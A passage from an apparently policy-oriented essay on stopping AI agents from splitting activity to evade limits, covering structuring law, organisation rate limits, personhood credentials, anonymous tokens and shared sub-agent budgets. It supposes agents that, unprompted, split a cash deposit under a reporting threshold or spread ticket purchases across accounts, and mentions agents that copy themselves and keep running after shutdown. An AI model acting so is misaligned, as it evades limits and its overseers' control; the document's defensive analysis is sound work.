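| US structuring law | The same reporting threshold | Any set of transactions, over any period | The purpose of evading a report |
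| US position limits | Set for each commodity (1,200 contracts for corn near delivery) | All positions a person controls, owns at least 10 percent of, or holds by agreement with others | Control, ownership or agreement |
| BOTS Act | The limit the ticket seller posts | Nothing has to be added | Circumventing a control that enforces the limit |
| EU procurement directive | 216,000 euros for a local authority's goods | The parts of one purchase | The effect of escaping the directive without an objective reason |

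Applying an intent test requires finding out why a person divided a transaction, usually long after the event. But the test can cover any pattern over any period, which is why Congress needed one for the customer with the daily cashier's checks.

A control test depends on who directs or owns what. A trader can work out her own total before she buys, and a regulator can check it without knowing her motives. The test fails when the regulator can't see the relationships, and AI services have the same problem when they try to link accounts by their behaviour. An effect test doesn't depend on relationships, but somebody has to decide what the purchase would have been if it hadn't been split.

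If software that enforces a limit in real time knows each agent's principal, it can apply a control test by adding up what that principal's agents have used. It could apply an effect test if each payment carried a project or order number. It can hardly judge intent in the fraction of a second before a payment goes through, so intent is more useful for deciding afterwards whether somebody deserves punishment.

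### An agent that splits without being told to

An agent might split a purchase without being told to, because a single large payment failed or because small ones go through faster. None of the laws in the table mentions this situation, and no court seems to have ruled on it, so the analysis below is inferred from the laws' wording.

A restaurant owner uses an agent to book couriers who take her cash to the bank, and tells it to keep the banking quick. The agent notices that deposits above 10,000 dollars involve an extra form, so it sends 18,000 dollars as 9,000 on Monday and 9,000 on Tuesday. The bank doesn't add deposits from different days. The structuring law applies to a person who acts with the purpose of avoiding the form, and the owner had no such purpose. The agent might have written in its log that it divided the money for that reason. Such an entry would be strong evidence against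 a human bookkeeper, but prosecutors cannot charge an agent. If the owner reads the log and lets the agent carry on, a prosecutor could argue that she now shares the purpose.

The futures rules are much more definite. Suppose the limit is 1,200 corn contracts, and a grain merchant runs three trading agents, each capped at 500. After a drought forecast, all three buy up to their caps, and the merchant holds 1,500 contracts, 300 over the limit. The merchant controls all three accounts, so the positions count together. US courts have not required proof that a trader meant to exceed a limit, and the merchant should have noticed that the agents' combined caps were above it.

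If the three agents instead belong to unrelated firms, their positions aren't added together, even if all three run the same language model and buy for the same reasons, because the firms share no ownership, control or agreement. A parent company and its subsidiary can also avoid adding their positions together if their trading systems are separately developed, but it isn't obvious that two agents built on the same model would count as separately developed.

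A fan might ask an agent for eight seats at a concert with a limit of six tickets. The agent has access to her account and her husband's, and buys four on each. Both accounts are genuine, and each has its own card. It is uncertain whether the agent circumvented a control. The Key Investment Group case may help to settle this, since the FTC's complaint also covers accounts belonging to friends and family. Civil penalties require actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, so a fan who only saw eight tickets arrive has a good defence.

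The EU rule is the strictest. If a town's AI purchasing agent divides the furniture contract into five orders, the town has broken the rule just as if an official had divided it. A competitor could ask a court to declare the contracts ineffective. The town probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that each of its agents, like the schools, has its own budget and makes its own decisions. The agents don't conclude contracts in their own right, and a group of agents working for one purchasing department looks much more like decentralised organisation than independence.

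Intent tests therefore leave the largest gap when agents split the transactions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions of their own, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of conduct. A court would then consider whether a reasonable owner of the restaurant would have checked what the agent was doing. That seems fair for a civil fine, but it is harder to defend for a crime that carries five years in prison.

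### Honest people near the threshold

The main objection to anti-splitting rules is that they catch people who had innocent reasons for dividing a transaction. The Supreme Court took this objection seriously in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to go with him to nearby banks. At each bank he bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000.

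A jury convicted him after the trial judge said that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four, because the penalty clause then applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people might keep deposits small for fear that bank reports would attract burglars, or to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Congress responded in September 1994 by giving structuring its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant meant to evade a report, but not that the defendant knew this was a crime.

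The intent test protected innocent people less than its wording suggests, because the government could take their money without a criminal trial. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could seize a bank account based only on a series of deposits just under 10,000 dollars, and the owner then had to fight to get the money back. In 2013 the IRS seized about 35,000 dollars from a family grocery in Michigan. The shop's insurance covered cash only up to 10,000 dollars, so the family deposited its cash before it reached that amount. The government eventually returned the money.

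In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration published a review of 278 IRS seizure cases based mainly on structuring. The money came from legal sources in 91 percent of them. Investigators usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money, so an innocent explanation came too late to prevent the harm. The review also found that the Justice Department had encouraged quick seizures that it could settle by negotiation, which made small businesses easier targets than drug traffickers.

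In 2014, the IRS announced that it would normally stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 made this restriction law. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner divided it to conceal another crime, and owners can get a prompt court hearing. Congress did not change the crime, so a person can still go to prison for structuring honestly earned money.

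The level of a threshold affects how many honest people come near it. The 10,000-dollar figure dates from the early 1970s and would be roughly 80,000 dollars today if it had kept up with prices. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from two members of Congress summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill before Congress, would raise the threshold to 30,000 dollars. FinCEN has instead lowered it to 1,000 dollars for some money services businesses near the Mexican border (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

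A company that looks for splitting among its own agents will have the same problem as the IRS. If each agent may spend up to 50 dollars per payment, many honest payments will fall just below 50, because an agent that knows the limit plans its purchases to fit. A run of 49-dollar payments is therefore a reason to add them up by supplier or project and show the total to a manager. Suspending every agent that makes such a run of payments will mostly stop agents that were obeying the limit.

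## Limits attached to the person or organisation behind the agents

A service can avoid much of the work of spotting suspicious patterns if it counts use by principal from the start. The futures rules already work this way, since a trader must add up every account she controls before comparing the total with the limit. Under the proposal for agents, the service can find out whom each agent acts for, or at least whether two agents act for the same party, and it counts the use of all of one principal's agents together.

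If a principal's limit is C, the combined use of all its agents may not exceed C, however many agents it has. Splitting activity then helps a principal only if it can pass as more than one principal, so how well the rule works depends on how well the service can tell principals apart.

### Organisation-wide limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that sell access to language models already apply a simple form of organisation-wide limit to their business customers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes monthly spending caps and per-minute limits for each organisation. OpenAI's guide likewise defines limits for organisations and projects, not for users. An organisation here is a customer record that can cover many employees, access keys and agents, so adding a key or an agent doesn't change its allowance.

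Both companies let customers set further limits within the organisation's overall limit. At Anthropic, the administrator can divide an organisation into workspaces and cap each one. The organisation's own limit still applies even if the workspace caps add up to more. Suppose the purchasing firm has a cap of 1,000 dollars a month and puts its fifty agents into five workspaces, each capped at 300. The workspace caps add up to 1,500 dollars, but the firm still can't spend more than 1,000, and a malfunction in one workspace costs at most 300.

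The lower limits keep one looping agent from stopping all the others. This matters more with a monthly cap than with a daily one, because an organisation that reaches its monthly cap loses access until the first day of the next month, unless it gets a higher limit sooner. The organisation's limit also catches use that the lower ones miss. Anthropic warns that a spending limit on the default workspace may not count some kinds of use, including some agent sessions, all of which count towards the organisation's limit. OpenAI also has separate hard spending limits for the organisation and the project, and a refused request returns a code that shows which one was reached.

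Customers can still spread work across models, because most models have their own per-minute limits. Both companies partly prevent this by making related models share a limit. At Anthropic, for example, Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8 share one. The monthly spending cap applies to all models combined.

Anthropic caps monthly spending at 500 dollars on its lowest standard tier, 1,000 on the next and 200,000 on the third. New organisations may start below all three, which the company describes as part of its fraud prevention, and their limits rise as they build a history. OpenAI moves organisations to higher tiers automatically as their total purchases grow. These tiers favour customers who keep their activity in one organisation. Someone who wanted to spend 200,000 dollars a month through organisations on Anthropic's lowest standard tier would need 400 of them, while a single organisation could move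 up to the third tier.

The tiers don't stop anyone from opening a second organisation, though, and the proxy networks that resold Claude opened thousands of accounts. To prevent that, a service has to tie its limits to something each person has only one of.

### Proof of personhood

A proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human, and each person can get at most one. Websites have long used rough substitutes. Reid and colleagues mention state documents, phone numbers and credit cards, and add that these checks are not easy to scale. The best-known attempt at a proof of personhood is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. It photographs people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. In March 2026 the company released AgentKit, a toolkit that lets an agent prove that a verified person is behind it.

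Exa, which sells web search to AI agents, uses AgentKit to hand out free trials. An agent without an Exa account normally pays for each request in digital dollars through x402, the payment system for agents mentioned earlier. The free trial works as follows:

1. A person with a verified World ID registers the agent's wallet in a registry called AgentBook. The wallet holds a private key with which the agent can sign messages. The person does this once for each agent.
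2. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa replies that payment is required and attaches a challenge, which is a short text to sign.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet and sends the request again.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous identifier for the person.
5. If that person has free requests left, Exa answers. If not, the agent has to pay.

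Each person gets 100 free requests a month for each of two endpoints (functions a program can call), one for searching and one for fetching page contents. The total is 200 however many agents the person registers. Because one employee is behind all fifty purchasing agents, they share 200 free requests a month, rather than the 10,000 they would have if each agent had its own trial. After that, the ordinary price applies.

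The identifier contains no name, but it is the same for all of a person's agents, so Exa can tell that they share an owner. AgentBook runs on a blockchain, so other services can presumably make the same lookup. If one agent reveals its owner's name, for example by ordering a parcel to a home address, the seller could connect the name to the person's other agents.

AgentKit combines two controls that Reid and colleagues list separately. Proof of personhood limits each human to one root credential, from which other credentials derive. Binding to a principal links each agent to a human, so others can see when several agents belong to the same person. A service that uses only proof of personhood can verify that its registered humans are distinct, but not whose agent it is dealing with. If it uses only binding, one person can register as several principals.

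Reid and colleagues call both of these controls "foundational" because other controls depend on them. They class detecting false identities from behaviour as "recovery", a control that limits the damage once an attack is under way. These labels describe what the controls do, not how strong they are, but they suggest putting the foundational controls in place first. A service that relies on detection alone can find the extra accounts only after they exist, and it will wrongly link some honest customers.

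Nobody currently issues such credentials for agents in general. Reid and colleagues explain that a commercial platform can identify its own agents, but agents that people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer, and no single company has a reason to vouch for agents it doesn't control. They compare this to website encryption before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated certificate issuer that made encrypted connections nearly universal. They know of no equivalent for agents, nor of any organisation with both the standing and the money to run one.

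### Counting without identifying

Websites usually recognise visitors by network address and details of their software. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that this works badly for agents because thousands of people's agents can run the same program in the same data centre. A site that blocks the address after an attack also blocks the platform's honest users. Cloudflare considers it an unacceptable privacy risk to identify each user instead. If every website asked for the same proof of identity, a person's agents would leave a trail across all of them. Sites therefore need a way to check that a visitor is within a limit without learning who the visitor is.

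Privacy Pass, an internet standard, uses tokens to limit each user. An attester vouches for users, an issuer signs tokens, and the site accepts each token once. For agents, the attester could be the AI platform. The user logs in, and the platform lets them collect up to, say, 100 tokens an hour from the issuer. Fifty agents working under that login share those 100 tokens. The limit applies when the user collects tokens, so the site doesn't need to know whose they are.

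This protects the user only if the issuer can't recognise the tokens later, and a technique called a blind signature ensures that it can't. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, keeping only the remainder after division by n, gives back the original number. The user generates a random token number m and another random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, mᵈ × r. The user divides by r to get mᵈ, the issuer's signature on m.

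With very small numbers, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The user's token number is 4 and r is 2. The user sends 4 × 2³ = 32, and the issuer returns the remainder when 32⁷ is divided by 33, which is also 32. The user divides this by 2 to get the signature, 16. Any site can check the signature, because 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4, the token number, when divided by 33. The issuer has seen neither the 4 nor the 16. If r had been 5, the issuer would have received 5 instead of 32, so it cannot learn anything about the token from the number it receives. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits and scramble m before signing.

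The limit depends on the attester enforcing it. Cloudflare considers the incentive to do so sufficient, because a platform that lets its users collect too many tokens can lose the issuer's trust. That seems plausible for a large platform, but less so for a small company set up to help users get around the limit.

Cloudflare also lists several technical weaknesses. Issuing a token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, which adds up over thousands of requests. A user can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare records, so the tokens don't provide a separate limit for each site. And once a user has 100 tokens, a site that detects an attack can refuse one request but can't stop the user from using the other 99 tokens.

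### Parallel and sequential credentials

Two newer designs address these weaknesses. An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) replaces the stack of tokens with one credential, good for up to N uses at each site. For each use, the holder picks a number between 1 and N and computes a tag from it, with a proof that the tag comes from a valid credential. The tags look random, so the site can't connect one visit to the next. But the same credential, site and number always produce the same tag, so the site can detect a reused number.

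This makes ARC well suited to fleets. Fifty agents can hold copies of one credential and use it at the same time, provided they agree on which agent uses which numbers. Copying the credential doesn't add uses, because there are still only N numbers.

An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) carries a balance. To spend from it, the holder reveals a one-time number and proves that the balance covers the amount spent, without revealing the balance. The holder does this by proving that the remaining balance can be written in binary, as 12 is written 1100, which is impossible for a negative amount. The proof shows that each digit is a zero or one and that together they represent the remaining balance, but keeps the digits hidden. The site then returns a new credential with the lower balance and a new one-time number that it can't recognise later.

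The holder of an ACT has to wait for a new credential before making the next request, so agents sharing one must take turns. If each request takes two seconds, fifty agents sharing one ACT need 100 seconds to make one request each, compared with two seconds with ARC. Copying the ACT doesn't help, because the site accepts its number only once. But ACT gives the site more control than ARC. The site can deduct more credits for a suspicious request, or withhold the new credential to cut off a user without learning their name.

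The table uses Cloudflare's measurements, with credentials good for up to 1,000 uses.

| | Blind-signed tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Single-use tokens | One credential with N uses at each site | One credential with a balance |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can cut off a user | No | No | Yes |
| Data the user sends per use | 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
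| Server's time per use | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.74 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds |

The newer schemes reduce the work of issuing credentials. A server needs 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens of an efficient single-use type. But checking each use takes more computation, and Cloudflare concludes that single-use tokens still require less server computation overall. It expects websites to combine the two newer schemes. A visitor would present an ARC credential once and exchange it for an ACT, with a balance that ordinary requests would barely reduce and suspicious ones would use up quickly.

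In both schemes, the issuer and the site must share a secret key, so if Cloudflare issued the credentials, only websites behind Cloudflare could accept them. Versions that any site could check are possible but less efficient.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has completed the standards for Privacy Pass and its blind-signed tokens. Its Privacy Pass working group had adopted ARC by April 2026, with one draft for the protocol and another for the cryptography. In October 2025 the group was still considering whether to adopt ACT.

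### Three attesters, three allowances

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to use ARC for automated visitors across many websites. A bot's operator first registers with an attester, which applies its own policy, such as confirming that a company exists or charging 100 dollars. The attester then signs an attestation that works at any number of sites.

When the bot visits a new site, it proves that it holds a valid attestation without revealing the attestation, and receives an ARC credential with the limit the site has chosen for that attester's customers. The proof includes a code computed from the attestation, the site's domain name and the current time window. A second attempt in the same window produces the same code, so the site refuses it. The code is different at each site, so two sites can't match their records.

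The site therefore gives each attestation its own allowance. But a person with accounts at three attesters has three attestations, which produce three unrelated codes. If the site allows 100 requests per attestation, that person gets 300. The site can't detect this, because the anonymity that protects honest users also hides the connection between the codes.

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap and its standards are low. They also point out that two clients can collude if they use different sites. Suppose Alice needs only a news archive and Bob only a map service, and each may make 100 requests to each site. If they share their attestations, Alice can make 200 requests to the archive and Bob 200 to the map service.

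The gap is much smaller than the one that per-agent limits leave open. If a site accepts M attesters, each attester registers a person only once, and each attestation brings c requests, a person can get at most M × c requests. The site chooses M, whereas the principal chooses the number of agents. With a limit of 100, fifty agents could make 5,000 requests, while a person registered with three attesters could make 300. A site that accepts three attesters could cap the total at about 100 by allowing 33 requests per attestation, but honest users registered with only one attester would then get only 33.

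To close the gap completely, attesters would need a common way to recognise people. If each person had one root credential, and the code depended on that instead of on the attestation, all three attestations would produce the same code at a given site. The attesters would then have to rely on the same register of people. They could instead compare customer lists, but that would give up much of the privacy the system is meant to provide.

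Even if every site counts perfectly, an ARC credential that allows 100 uses per site allows 1,000 requests across ten sites. That is acceptable if each site is protecting its own capacity, but the scheme can't cap what one person's agents do across the internet as a whole.

Anonymity also rules out some other controls. Rescorla and Barnes say their system can't support lists of approved or banned bots, or audits of what a particular bot did. They published the design as a draft for discussion, before it had received much security analysis, and the draft was due to expire on 10 October 2026.

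### Lending, exclusion and the power of issuers

A personhood credential shows that a distinct person registered an agent, but not that the person has any other connection to it. An operator could pay a thousand people to register its agents and collect a thousand allowances. If each allowance is 200 free searches worth two dollars a month, the operator can't profitably offer more than two dollars for it, and few people would bother to sell. If the allowance were worth 100 dollars a month, many would sell, especially where 100 dollars is a large part of a monthly income. Proof of personhood can therefore protect small allowances much better than large ones.

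People also have a reason not to lend a credential they can't replace, because a ban could shut them out of every service that checks it. This deterrent is harsh on people whose credentials were stolen. It also requires services to find out about bans and thefts, and Reid and colleagues note that decentralised systems have no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Those systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for a long time.

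Some people have no passport or smartphone, and others will refuse to have their eyes photographed. Exa softens the effect by letting unregistered agents pay the normal price, which is reasonable for a company that offers free trials but doesn't help the people who most need free access. Existing checks exclude people too. Cloudflare says that mobile users have particular trouble with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), and that sites more often block people who use private networks to hide their location.

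A service could accept several kinds of proof, such as a passport, a phone number or an in-person check. Somebody who has all three could then claim three allowances, the same problem that arises with several attesters. Each additional kind of proof lets in more honest people but makes the count of people less exact. For a free trial worth a few dollars, I expect most services to prefer the less exact count.

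The issuer of a personhood credential can refuse people, withdraw their credentials or invent people who don't exist. An issuer that invented a thousand people would control a thousand allowances, and the system's anonymity would help to hide them, since a site sees only valid credentials. Privacy Pass limits the issuer's power by letting the attester know who the user is but not which sites they visit, while the site sees the visit but not who made it. In Rescorla and Barnes's design, a site can't discriminate among customers of the same attester, but it can refuse the attester altogether, and the attester can refuse a customer.

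Competition would weaken any single attester. Rescorla and Barnes compare attesters to the companies that issue website certificates, which all have to meet the same requirements. But they also want a bot to need only a few credentials, so that sites don't keep asking for new ones. They doubt that small sites could act as their own attesters, because bots would not bother to register with them. A large network that hosts many websites could do so. The result would probably be a few powerful attesters, which would reduce the differences between them and give each more control over who can use the web.

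### Companies and large organisations

The fifty purchasing agents work for a company, which cannot verify itself with an iris scan, so under AgentKit an employee would have to register them with a personal credential. If five employees registered ten agents each, the company would get five free allowances, and each employee's own shopping agent would share a counter with the ten company agents that employee had registered. If an employee left, those ten agents would still carry that person's identifier.

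Per-person limits are therefore wrong for companies, and the obvious alternative is to set limits per organisation account. At Exa, an agent that presents an ordinary account key skips the personal trial and goes straight to normal billing. A service that relies on organisation accounts has to tell companies apart, and one owner can register several. In the United States, founding a company doesn't necessarily reveal who owns it. Arbel and colleagues cite Wyoming, where the founding documents of a limited liability company need to give only its name and the details of a registered agent (a local contact for legal papers). They also note that the Treasury exempts companies created in the US from reporting their owners.

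A service that wants to count usage by business group would have to ask customers who owns them. It could borrow the futures regulator's test and combine the usage of companies that are under common control or share an owner with a stake of at least 10 percent. That is realistic for customers who spend millions. For a customer who spends 50 dollars a month, asking would cost more than the information was worth, so the service would have to rely on a card number and a low starting limit.

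Counting by principal can also be unfair to large organisations. If every principal may send 1,000 requests a day, a sole trader can use all 1,000, while a bank with 100,000 employees has one request per employee every hundred days. The limit would probably lead the bank's staff to use personal accounts, which is the kind of splitting it was meant to prevent.

This objection applies to a flat limit and not to the shared counter, because an organisation's limit can rise with its payments or its number of employees. OpenAI's tiers, which rise with total purchases, are a rough example. They suit a large, established customer better than a large new one, which has to spend more or negotiate to get a higher limit. Free allowances are different, because they are usually meant to give each person a little, and a bank doesn't need a hundred thousand free trials.

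### Agents with no clear owner

Some agents have no principal that anyone can find. The owner may have died, the company that launched the agent may have closed, or the agent may be a copy that another agent started and nobody shut down. Reid and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing capacity and keep running after the company believes it has switched them off. Such agents may still be traceable to the company, but nobody there is supervising them.

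More often, the person or organisation behind the agents is hiding. Arbel and colleagues argue that everyone who uses agents risks being liable for what the agents do, and so would prefer, other things being equal, that the agents were hard to trace. Counting by principal adds to this incentive if a service gives each untraceable agent its own allowance, because an agent that can be traced to its principal has to share one allowance with the rest of the fleet.

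A service can remove the gain from running many copies of an unknown agent by refusing unknown agents, charging them for everything, or making them all share one counter. With a shared counter, one greedy operator can use up the allowance of everyone else who wants to stay anonymous. Charging from the first request, as Exa does, avoids that problem, provided the agent can pay and the limit exists to protect capacity. If the limit exists to prevent harm, payment doesn't help, and the service may have to turn unknown agents away.

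Arbel and colleagues propose a legal remedy, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a corporation that humans own and AIs run, and that can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its founders would have to disclose the human owners, and any change of owner would have to appear in a public record.

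Each A-corp would have a cryptographic key, and its AI manager could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to look at network settings but not change them. Whenever an agent acted for the A-corp, it would present its permission, which the other party would check against a national registry in a fraction of a second. After an accident, investigators could follow the chain of signatures from the action to the A-corp and then to its owners, even if the agents involved had since disappeared. They wouldn't need to decide whether seventeen copies of a program are one agent or seventeen.

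The important question is whether limits should apply per A-corp or per owner. Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that AIs might create a separate A-corp for every instance. They reply that registration and start-up capital cost money and that separate entities would get in the way of the work, noting that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain nothing by doing so. If each A-corp had its own allowance, registering another would be worthwhile whenever the allowance was worth more than the registration cost.

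A service would therefore have to count by owner, which the proposal makes difficult because, to protect privacy, the credential normally shows the other party only the A-corp. Investigators can find out who owns it if they need to. The registry could solve this by giving each service a code for the owner that is the same for all of that owner's A-corps but different at every other service, much like the codes in anonymous credentials. Arbel and colleagues don't discuss this, since they are concerned with liability, not quotas.

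They do explain why they think a voluntary registry would fail. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false credentials, some of the businesses they deal with will prefer anonymity, and others will find it convenient not to ask. They would therefore require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses to check that they have. A business that didn't check could share liability for the harm. The duty to check matters most for a quota, because a service that already has to look up every agent's registration can count by owner with little extra work.

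The registry doesn't exist, although Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software. Because agents trade across borders, other countries would also have to recognise the registry. Arbel and colleagues also rely on the fact that an agent can't run without computing power, a constraint that requires no new law. Usually someone sells the agent that power and has a customer record and a bill. If the agent's owner disappears, the agent may stop when the bill goes unpaid. This doesn't work if the agent runs on stolen capacity, on its owner's own machines, or on an account with enough money to last for years.

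## One budget shared by an agent and its sub-agents

A company can register the agents it launches, so it knows which sub-agents belong to which agent. It still has to decide how much the sub-agents may spend and whose allowance that comes out of.

A per-agent limit gives each sub-agent its own allowance. Under a shared budget, an agent and all its sub-agents draw on one allowance, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase the total they can use.

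### Charging the activity

The idea of a shared budget comes from operating systems. The Share scheduler charged processor time to users instead of processes, but that didn't help a web server, which handles thousands of customers under one user's name. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999), in *Resource Containers*, argued that the system should charge each independent activity, such as answering one customer's request, however many processes work on it.

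Banga and colleagues' web server handed some requests to separate programs that computed pages on demand. Because Unix treated each program as a new consumer, four such requests at once left the main server with 40 percent of the processor and cut its output of ordinary pages to 44 percent of the maximum. Banga and colleagues introduced the resource container, an account for one activity, and let any process or thread (a strand of work within a process) charge the resources it uses to the container it is working for. A new thread starts in its creator's container. Containers can also be nested, and a parent with 70 percent of the machine shares that 70 percent with its children.

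An agent's task corresponds to the activity, and its sub-agents correspond to the threads. Inheritance matters because it means sub-agents' spending is counted by default. If a programmer had to attach the parent's label to each sub-agent, forgetting one would leave that sub-agent's spending uncounted.

### A ceiling for each child, or a sum for all

Software that passes a budget from a parent agent to its children can follow either of two rules. Under the ceiling rule, no child may have a larger limit than its parent. Under the sum rule, the children's limits together may not exceed the parent's.

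The ceiling rule, under which no agent has a larger limit than its parent, does not cap total spending. A parent with a limit of 100 dollars can start ten children with 100 dollars each, which together can spend 1,000 dollars. If each child starts ten more on the same terms, the hundred grandchildren can spend another 10,000.

The sum rule does limit total spending, provided it also counts what the parent itself spends. A parent that has spent 30 of its 100 dollars may then give its sub-agents at most 70. Transfers between agents don't change the total, because every dollar one agent gives out is a dollar another receives. All the agents together can therefore spend at most what the first agent received, however many generations of sub-agents there are.

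The ceiling rule remains in use because it is easy to check. The checker needs only the child's limit and its parent's, not those of any siblings. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for proving who delegated what to an agent, uses such ceilings. An agent can state in a signed token that a sub-agent may spend up to 50 cents, but the party checking the token doesn't track what the sub-agent has spent. The protocol leaves tracking total spending to the software that runs the agents.

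Ceilings also work well for permissions, since ten agents that may read a folder can together see only what one of them could see alone. That may be why designers carry ceilings over to money. But Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two sub-agents can hold the same narrow permission without widening it, while only one of them can spend the last dollar.

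### The sum rule in practice

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the sum rule to agents that run on language models. It cites a research system in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. In the paper's design, an agent that delegates work gives each sub-agent a contract, which can limit its tokens (the small units of text a model processes), web searches and running time. The parent can divide its budget equally, by expected difficulty, or according to what the sub-agents request. It normally holds back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and surprises, and whatever a finished sub-agent hasn't used returns to the common pool.

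To test the rule, Ye and Tan had three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a reporter, work through 50 topics with a combined limit of 100,000 tokens per topic. They found no violations, but the software checks the sum when it hands out the budgets, so a violation would have meant a bug. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000, or 40 percent too many, by the time the system halted it. The limits still added up correctly. If the other two agents had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the total would have been 116,000.

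The overrun was possible because the system checks token use only between actions, and a call to a language model is a single action. The exact number of tokens is known only when the call ends. An agent that has used 39,000 of its 40,000 tokens passes the check and may then make a call that uses 17,000. The system stops the agent at the next check, when it has used 56,000. An agent working alone can overrun its budget by at most one call, but ten agents working at the same time on a shared budget can overrun it by ten calls.

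Even with this weakness, limits prevent most of the loss from a runaway agent. On 70 programming problems, pairs of agents with limits used 90 percent fewer tokens than pairs without. The pairs with limits solved 53 percent of the problems instead of 60 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. They also had three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token budget alone doesn't explain the reduction in tokens.

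### A theorem about chains

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves a theorem about delegation that resembles the sum rule but is different. It concerns an agent's blast radius, the damage the agent could do if an attacker took it over. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1. In Muruaga's examples, a shared team document scores 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. Each agent has a ceiling on the damage score it may use up. Its blast radius is the set of resources it has permission to use whose scores fit within what remains of that ceiling.

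According to the theorem, a child's blast radius never extends beyond its parent's. The child's permissions are at most the parent's, its ceiling is no higher, and everything the parent has already used counts against it from the start. Each of these conditions either shrinks the child's blast radius or leaves it unchanged, and the same argument applies to the child's own children.

Suppose a parent agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2. It has 0.8 left, which is enough to reach a customer record but not the production database. By default, each step of delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. A child has a ceiling of 0.7 and inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.5 left, which is enough to reach the team document but not the customer record. An attacker who takes over the child can do less damage than one who takes over the parent.

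If the parent starts ten such children, each satisfies the theorem, but each can damage a different team document, for a total of 4.0 against the parent's remaining 0.8. The theorem bounds each chain from the first agent down to one descendant. It doesn't bound the sum over siblings. Muruaga's budgets limit how deep delegation may go but not how many children an agent may have. Keeping one running total for the whole session would bound the siblings too, and would be compatible with the theorem, but the proof doesn't require it.

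The 99 test scenarios all follow chains of two to eight steps, so they don't test this case. Muruaga also reports that an attacker can get around the rules on forbidden combinations of actions by spreading them over several sessions. Budgets are also set up per session, so a second session would presumably have its own budget.

### Two agents read the same balance

The sum rule assumes that the software always knows how much is left, which is difficult when several agents spend at the same time. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget with 60 dollars left, and each wants to buy something for 40:

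1. Agent A reads the balance and sees 60.
2. Agent B reads the balance and also sees 60.
3. A pays 40 and records a new balance of 20.
4. B pays 40 and records a new balance of 20.

Both agents followed the rule, but together they have spent 80 dollars of a 60-dollar budget, and the record shows 20 left. Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on whether B reads the balance before or after A updates it. With language models, many seconds can pass between reading the balance and updating it, while the agent waits for the model to answer.

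In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets in open-source projects and reproduced the race condition in an experiment. Three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each made one call that cost 23. All three checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so they spent a total of 69 units in each of 30 trials. Khan had set the model to answer almost identically each time, so the trials are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent tests.

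The table shows the results of other arrangements. In each, a sub-agent had to set aside 31 units, a cautious estimate of what its call might use.

| Arrangement | Cap | Sub-agents allowed to proceed | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no protection | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared balance, one agent at a time sets money aside | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Fixed share of a third each | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed share of a third each | 100 | 3 | 69 |

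Every protected arrangement kept within its cap, but none with a cap of 60 units used the budget well. Although two calls would have cost 46 units in total, the shared balance allowed only one because each was estimated at 31. With fixed shares of 20, no sub-agent had enough to cover the estimate for one call.

### Reserve, confirm, cancel

The protection in the second row of the table is a reservation, much like a hotel's hold on a guest's card. The steps are:

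1. The agent works out the most that the action could cost.
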